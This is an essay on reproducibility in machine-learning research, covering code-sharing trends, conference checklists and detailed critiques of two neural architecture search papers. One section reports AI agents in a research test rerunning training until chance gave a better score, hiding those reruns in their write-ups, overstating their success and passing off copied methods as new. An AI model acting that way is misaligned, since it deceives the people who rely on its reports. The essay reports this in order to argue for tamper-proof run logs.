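In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a reproducibility checklist and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Organisers expected code only for accepted papers, by the final-version deadline, and did not make it mandatory. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers said in 5,298 survey answers that code was available, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that it had helped. Pineau and colleagues found that papers with code got higher scores from reviewers, although better-prepared authors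 may be more likely to share code.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) is the largest study of how reporting has since changed. The researchers used a language model to check whether 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 gave each of seven kinds of information, such as a link to code, the hardware, and the library versions. The share of experimental papers that linked to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share that gave at least five of the seven kinds rose from 8% to 43%.

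Coakley and colleagues then compared how fast documentation improved each year before and after each conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Documentation was already improving beforehand, and the rate was higher afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons (seven kinds of information at five conferences), about what chance would produce.

This is weaker support than it seems for the objection that checklists are mostly box-ticking. Some trends had to slow because they had little room left to grow. The use of open datasets, for instance, had reached 91% by 2024. For ICML, the "after" period was only two years. The effect may also depend on the conference. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist the longest, improvement sped up for five of the seven kinds of information, compared with one of seven at AAAI.

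The clearest gain with checklists was in hardware reporting, which increased faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the yearly increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. Naming a GPU takes one sentence, so checklists plausibly work best when authors know the answer and merely forgot to write it down. Checklists did not noticeably speed up code release, which takes more work.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They base this on an earlier study that reproduced six of seven papers with code and data and five of 15 with data only. The 95% interval for a success rate of six in seven is about 49% to 97%, so the estimate is very rough.

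A link to code is also not the same as code. Hicsonmez and colleagues had a program follow the links in papers from five conferences and had a language model inspect whatever the program found. The figures for ICML 2025 were:

| Stage | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,339 | 100% |
| Contains a link that looks like code | 2,734 | 82% |
| The program could copy the linked code | 1,947 | 58% |
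| Includes training or test code | 1,485 | 44% |
| Includes training code | 1,317 | 39% |
| Includes trained weights | 532 | 16% |

Some of the failed links pointed to other people's tools, and purely theoretical papers need no code. Even so, fewer than half of the papers came with any working material. Coakley and colleagues found a higher rate largely because they counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link.

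Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025, but their counts show it clearly only for training code, which a stranger needs most. Since each conference's previous edition, the share of papers with training code fell from 46% to 35% at ICCV, from 47% to 36% at NeurIPS, from 49% to 45% at ICLR, from 43% to 39% at CVPR and from 40% to 39% at ICML. The NeurIPS figure is the least certain because the number of failed links there more than doubled in one year, possibly due to a fault in the program that followed them.

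Conferences could do more by checking the released material than by asking authors about it. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that a reviewer open each link before the conference starts, and a program could do most of this. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that NeurIPS also made the challenge to reproduce papers an official track in 2026, so people who rerun others' work can publish their results alongside ordinary papers. The 2019 challenge drew 173 submissions for 1,427 accepted papers, and the chance of a conference publication might attract more people.

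### When a firm can't release its code

Companies may refuse to release code because it contains trade secrets or depends on internal software, and some data is confidential. Lindauer and Hutter acknowledge this but note that industrial labs have released the code for ENAS, DARTS and NAS-Bench-101. They also expect labs that share code to have an advantage in hiring, since top researchers want to publish at conferences that value code sharing.

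Industrial papers are no longer worse documented than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues made 378 comparisons by conference, year and kind of information. Papers with an industry author were better documented in 200 of them and purely academic papers in 177. But the share of papers from industry has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Companies may now publish only the work they are happy to share, which would make the industrial papers a selected group.

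Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that a firm gains little by keeping its code secret. If the paper is detailed enough for others to rebuild the method, withholding the code only delays competitors, and if it isn't, the paper has little scientific value. The argument is sound for a paper that proposes a method but weaker for a report on a deployed system, where a short delay may be worth a lot of money.

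A firm that can't release everything can still add results on a public dataset, as Pineau and colleagues suggest for confidential data. It can release the trained weights with the code that runs them, which lets others check the score but not the search. For a NAS method, it could also publish a version that runs on a tabular benchmark.

Hicsonmez and colleagues mainly propose giving reviewers two things that rarely contain secrets. The first is the training log, with the settings, the error at each step and the final scores. The second is a file of the model's outputs on the test data, with the short program that turns them into a score. Five experienced reviewers tried checking the second, which took about five minutes with a simple scoring program and 45 to 60 minutes with a longer one.

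A log can expose mistakes that don't appear in the paper. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 96, one epoch takes 521 steps and 600 epochs take 312,600. If the log shows 375,000 steps, the run used 60,000 images per epoch, the size of the training and test sets combined. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that someone could forge the log or the outputs, but the check would catch honest errors and make fraud harder.

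Logs are useful for open work too, because few readers can afford to rerun it. Li and Talwalkar's experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Papers written by AI agents

Logs are most needed when an AI agent runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a better post-training method for a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

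Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement, but both agents implied success in their write-ups. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores. Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Both also presented their methods as new, although their reasoning showed that they had drawn on existing work.

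Here is an invented log of the kind that would expose the reruns. The baseline scores 61.8.

| Run | Settings | Seed | Score | In the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | New method | 1 | 61.2 | No |
| 15 | Same as run 14 | 2 | 62.0 | No |
| 16 | Same as run 14 | 3 | 60.7 | No |
| 17 | Same as run 14 | 4 | 63.9 | Yes |

The write-up would report a gain of 2.1 points. The four runs average 61.95, so the method gained about 0.15, which is well within the noise. Readers need the list of all the runs, because rerunning run 17 from its code and seeds would only give 63.9 again.

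Other omissions call for other material:

| What a write-up leaves out | What lets a reader catch it |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs with only the best one reported | A log of every run, with its settings and seed |
| The method takes longer to train | The running time of every run |
| The method copies earlier work | The agent's full transcript, and a comparison of its code with the code it started from |
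| The new component does almost nothing | Code that can switch the component off, with the scores of runs without it |

In Epoch's test, Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Comparing the methods at similar running times reduced the figure to 15%. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score with a partial copy of the human method and did not disclose the copying. The copying was evident from its transcript, where it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

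This is one task with a handful of models, so it doesn't show how often agents mislead. But other work also suggests that the text of a paper is not enough to judge it by. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying solely on an automated reviewer to judge papers by AI agents, and reports three kinds of failure that were found when the review also covered the material behind the papers. Similarly, in LLM program search, Oved and colleagues could tell only from the saved programs that a winning program had reported false prices.

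Transcripts are less dependable than logs, because an agent may not write down its reasons. But a log is only as reliable as whoever writes it, so the software that launches the training runs should record each one automatically, where the agent can't edit or delete the entries.

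## Checking a paper against the list

A reviewer has to judge a comparison from the finished paper, its appendices and perhaps a link to code. The checklist by Lindauer and Hutter has 16 yes-or-no questions for this purpose: five on code, eight on comparison and three on reporting. The table gives each question a short name.

| Group | Box | Where to look | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
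| Code | Final training code | Link on the first page | Only trained weights |
| Code | Search space code | Repository, or the name of an existing benchmark | A diagram without a list of operations |
| Code | Final training settings and seeds | Appendix table | "We follow DARTS", with no further detail |
| Code | NAS method code | Repository | Evaluation code only |
| Code | NAS method settings and seeds | Appendix table | No seed numbers |
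| Comparison | Same NAS benchmark | Caption of the main table | Every baseline carries a citation and nobody reran it |
| Comparison | Confounding factors | Notes on hardware | Times from different GPUs in one column |
| Comparison | Ablations | After the main results | Results for the full method only |
| Comparison | Same evaluation protocol | Description of how each method's final score arises | Best run for one method, average for another |
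| Comparison | Performance over time | Plot with computation on one axis | A single budget |
| Comparison | Random search | Main table | No random search, or no budget for it |
| Comparison | Multiple runs | Explanation of the ± | The ± covers only final trainings |
| Comparison | Tabular or surrogate benchmark | Experimental setup | Two or three runs where a lookup would allow hundreds |
| Reporting | Tuning | Appendix | "Slightly tuned", with no time given |
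| Reporting | End-to-end time | Footnote to the cost column | "Search cost" without the choice among finalists |
| Reporting | Other details | Appendix | No GPU type or library versions |

A tick means only that the experiment was run. A paper gets a tick for comparing its method with random search even if random search performed better, so the reviewer still has to read the result.

### Two papers from 2026

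*LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a weight-sharing search that takes about seven minutes. The program first trains the shared network for 25 epochs. Then, in each of 60 rounds, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES proposes 12 architectures, and the program compares them with the best one so far. Before scoring an architecture, the program gives a copy of the shared weights six extra training updates, which Gandhi and colleagues call calibration. A search makes 780 such evaluations.

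The other paper is the one on AgentNAS by Jeong and colleagues, which combines a language model with an ordinary NAS method.

| Box | LESS | AgentNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Final training code | Linked | Linked |
| Search space code | Met, existing spaces | Cannot tell, as each run creates a new space |
| Final training settings and seeds | Met | Partly, chosen optimisers missing |
| NAS method code | Linked | Linked |
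| NAS method settings and seeds | Met | Met |
| Same NAS benchmark | Only in its own experiments | Not met |
| Confounding factors | Partly | Partly |
| Ablations | Met | Met |
| Same evaluation protocol | Partly | Not met for published baselines |
| Performance over time | Own method only | Six of 17 tasks |
| Random search | Met | Met, one run |
| Multiple runs | Met, but only three searches per dataset in the DARTS space | Six of 17 tasks |
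| Tabular or surrogate benchmark | Met | Not applicable |
| Tuning | Partly | Not met |
| End-to-end time | Met | Met |
| Other details | Met | Mostly, no library versions in the text |

Both papers link to a repository, but a reviewer has to open it before ticking a code box.

### LESS

Gandhi and colleagues make two main claims: that calibration helps the search return a better architecture, and that the method competes with much slower ones. The evidence for calibration is good. They ran each search with and without it, starting from the same trained network. On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, calibration raised validation accuracy by an average of 0.53 points over 16 pairs of searches, and by 0.67 points over eight more pairs with new seeds. Accuracy was higher with calibration in 19 of the 24 pairs, and the 95% interval for the average gain is 0.26 to 0.89 points.

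They also correctly counted each independently seeded search as one observation, which gives 24 per version. Counting every architecture evaluation instead would have given 18,720 and made almost any difference look significant. Lindauer and Hutter don't expect as many as 24 runs from weight-sharing methods.

The calibration claim is well supported on CIFAR-10 but remains open on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. Gandhi and colleagues chose their settings on CIFAR-10, and the eight new seeds used the same dataset and the same table of results. On CIFAR-100, calibration gained 0.09 points over eight pairs, with an interval from −1.05 to 1.22. On ImageNet16-120, they ran only the calibrated version.

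The paper discloses its tuning more fully than most do. The appendix lists 16 earlier pairs of searches and a test of six starting spreads for CMA-ES, with four seeds each. If these searches ran as fast as the final ones, they took about five GPU hours, more than 40 times the reported seven minutes. The paper doesn't give that total, or the alternatives tried for a rule that steers the search away from skip connections and empty connections. Five GPU hours is still little, so the extra time hardly affects the claim that LESS is fast.

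The claim of competitiveness is much weaker. These are test accuracies on NAS-Bench-201:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no search | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Random search, separate training | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| LESS | 93.19% | 69.62% | 43.72% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 87.66% | 58.33% | 31.14% |

Gandhi and colleagues left out ResNet, a hand-designed network that beats LESS on two of the three datasets. The ResNet figures come from *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021). They included random search, which wins on all three, but don't report how long it took, so readers can't tell how much more computation it used. It isn't surprising that random search beats a weight-sharing method here, since *NAS-Bench-201* reported in 2020 that the methods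 without shared weights, including random search, did best.

LESS does use far less computation than random search with separate training. Over eight runs, its CIFAR-10 architectures ranked above 93.5% of the search space on average. Ten random architectures would include a better one about half the time, but training ten networks for 200 epochs takes more than five GPU hours at ten seconds an epoch, so LESS is a quick way to find a fairly good architecture. Gandhi and colleagues also ran a fairer version of random search, which replaced CMA-ES with random proposals but kept the same fast scoring. CMA-ES found the better architecture for all eight seeds, with an average test accuracy of 93.39% against 92.08%.

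The results in the DARTS space add almost nothing to the case for LESS. Gandhi and colleagues trained three architectures for each dataset and reported each one's best test accuracy over 600 epochs, so they used the test images to choose the epoch. The average CIFAR-10 error was 3.05% at the best epochs and 3.16% after the last epoch, and they report both, so the reader can correct for this. The larger problem is that the 214 random DARTS architectures of Yang and colleagues averaged 2.97% under a similar recipe. Three random architectures would often average 3.16% or worse, so there is no sign that LESS beat random sampling here.

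The search logs are consistent with this. In three of the six DARTS searches, the architecture that LESS returned had ranked first in all 60 rounds. It was therefore among the first 13 candidates, and the other 59 rounds did not change the result.

Each final training took six to eight hours, which explains why there are only three per dataset, all with the same training seed. Training eight random architectures as a baseline would have taken about 2.4 GPU days. That is much longer than the 43-minute search, but probably feasible for a group that had already done six such trainings.

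### Agentic Neural Architecture Search

Jeong and colleagues mainly claim that AgentNAS beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. Their main tables show one run per task, with seed 42. They repeated the whole pipeline with ten seeds on six of the tasks, and say that the main result on Spherical was among the best of the ten. The table shows test errors, in percent except for Darcy Flow.

| Task | Best published baseline | AgentNAS, seed 42 | AgentNAS, average of ten seeds |
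|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 48.23 | 38.71 | 45.21 |
| CIFARTile | 7.72 | 8.48 | 9.09 |
| Chesseract | 31.17 | 31.39 | 34.59 |
| NinaPro | 6.37 | 8.04 | 8.21 |
| Language | 2.08 | 0.49 | 2.10 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.0066 |

Seed 42 beat the ten-seed average on all six tasks, but luck is enough to explain this. It beat the median on five of the six, and an ordinary seed would do at least that well 11% of the time. Using averages instead of single runs changes Language from a clear win to a tie and lowers the win count from 11 to 10.

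The other eight wins rest on one run each. Some margins are large enough that an unlucky run would still have won, such as an error of 0.97% against 3.97% on GeoClassing. Others are too small for that, such as 0.27 against 0.28 on ECG, a heart-rhythm task. AgentNAS probably beats published results on most of these tasks, but the exact number of wins is unreliable.

Running more seeds was only partly feasible. According to the paper's cost table, two extra runs on each of the other 11 tasks would have cost about $1,400 but occupied the eight-GPU machine for about 75 days. Ten seeds on every task would have taken nearly a year.

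Copied baselines are the larger weakness, because their search spaces, training recipes and hardware all differ from those of AgentNAS. Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of the training recipe by retraining their networks with the one used by einspace, the earlier NAS method, and the networks still beat einspace on four of six tasks. In one of the two benchmark suites, they also compared AgentNAS with whichever of six conventional NAS methods did best on each task, which favours the baselines. But on the ten tasks of the other suite, AgentNAS used about 3,400 GPU hours, while GAEA DARTS, a weight-sharing method, used about 320. The GPUs weren't the same, but GAEA DARTS might have found better networks with ten times as much computation.

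The paper's second claim is that a language model should design the network first and hand over to NAS once its own proposals stop improving. In the ten-seed experiment, NAS significantly improved the language model's network on Spherical, CIFARTile and Chesseract (p = 0.014, 0.042 and 0.005), but not on the other three tasks. After a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0083, only the Chesseract result remains significant. The experiment also compares 320 evaluations with 160, so it does not show that NAS helped more than another 160 proposals from the language model would have. The paper's evidence for that is a separate equal-budget comparison, which apparently used only one run for each combination of task and model.

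The evidence in AgentNAS that the search space matters more than the search method is stronger. In the space its language model built, random search and regularised evolution each won on three of six tasks. Random search with 160 evaluations in that space had errors of 0.46% on Language, 11.28% on CIFARTile and 33.51% on Chesseract. In einspace's search space, random search with 1,000 evaluations had errors of 12.99%, 69.10% and 38.54%. The training recipes also differed: einspace trained for 64 epochs and AgentNAS for 200 to 300. But the networks that evolution found in the AgentNAS space had errors of 1.81%, 17.99% and 30.79% even under einspace's recipe, so the recipe can't explain most of the gap.

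Readers can't judge the effects of two gaps from the paper alone. Jeong and colleagues say that they used the same prompts for every task, but not which tasks they used while developing the prompts and the pipeline. If those were among the 17 tasks, the results are somewhat optimistic. And because the language model writes a new search space in each run, anyone trying to reproduce the results needs the generated spaces as well as the code used to generate them.

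### The order for a reader with ten minutes

Someone with little time should start with the checklist items that can change a paper's conclusion most, judging by the effect sizes in the earlier sections' experiments.

| Order | Boxes | How much they can matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same NAS benchmark, same evaluation protocol | Training recipes moved CIFAR-10 accuracy by over 3 points, while the best of eight search methods gained 0.69 over random sampling |
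| 2 | Random search | A stronger random search removed about half of DARTS's lead on images and four fifths on text |
| 3 | Multiple runs | Four searches with identical settings had errors from 2.98% to 4.00% |
| 4 | End-to-end time, performance over time | The cost of ENAS rose from half a GPU day to six once all steps counted |
| 5 | Tuning | A better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast |
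| 6 | Ablations | On Spherical, the network alone explained 7.5 of a 27.7-point gain |
| 7 | The other eight boxes | A rerun of DARTS without the original seeds had an error of 2.78%, against 2.76% published |

The first three items on the list take about five minutes to check, because the answers are usually in the main table, its caption and the description of the setup. For LESS, the main table alone shows that random search had higher accuracy. For AgentNAS, the captions include the words "single run with random seed 42".

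Ablations come late in the list because they mostly affect how a gain is explained, not whether it exists. They move to the top when the explanation is the paper's main claim, as with calibration in LESS. The boxes about code come last because missing code rarely makes a result wrong. They matter more when a baseline is a reimplementation, as with the three versions of TRPO, and in LLM program search, where the winning program may have scored well by exploiting the scorer.

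The list's order suits NAS on image datasets. For fine-tuned language models, the check for repeated runs should come first, because in the Greek reasoning experiments changing the seed shifted accuracy by more than any effect the researchers had measured.

### What the checklist leaves out

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* warns that selecting on the test set gives optimistic results, but its checklist has no box for this. The box on evaluation protocols requires only that all methods use the same protocol, so a paper that reports the best test epoch for every method would pass.

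The list also omits statistical power. LESS meets the requirement for multiple runs on CIFAR-100 with eight pairs. The paired differences had a standard deviation of about 1.36 points, so eight pairs had only about a one in five chance of detecting a gain as large as the one on CIFAR-10. An 80% chance would have taken about 44 pairs. At the speed Gandhi and colleagues report, 44 pairs would take under seven hours on their GPU, so they could have run that many.

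The checklist also predates searches by language models and has no item on the model's prior knowledge. On Darcy Flow, Jeong and colleagues report that all three of the Claude models they tried proposed a Fourier neural operator, the design introduced in the paper that the dataset comes from. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but the result is weak evidence of how the system would do on a problem nobody has published on. For seven other tasks, they hid the task's name and description from the model, which then identified the subject correctly only for Chesseract. They also ran the pipeline with the description on four of these tasks. With it, the error fell from 2.42% to 0.88% on AddNIST and from 3.53% to 1.03% on MultNIST, barely changed on Gutenberg, and rose from 31.39% to 35.34% on Chesseract. They suggest that the model explores less when it thinks it knows the answer. That may be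 true, but two runs on Chesseract with different seeds typically differ by about as much as this rise.

The checklist also has no box for whether the task is worth solving. Lindauer and Hutter raise this in the paper itself, comparing the field's reliance on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank to "testing on our training set of two samples". They argue that running existing methods on a new application and releasing that application as a benchmark would do more lasting good than a slightly better method. A reviewer could ask who would use a gain of half a point on CIFAR-10, particularly in a search space where a standard ResNet already does better.
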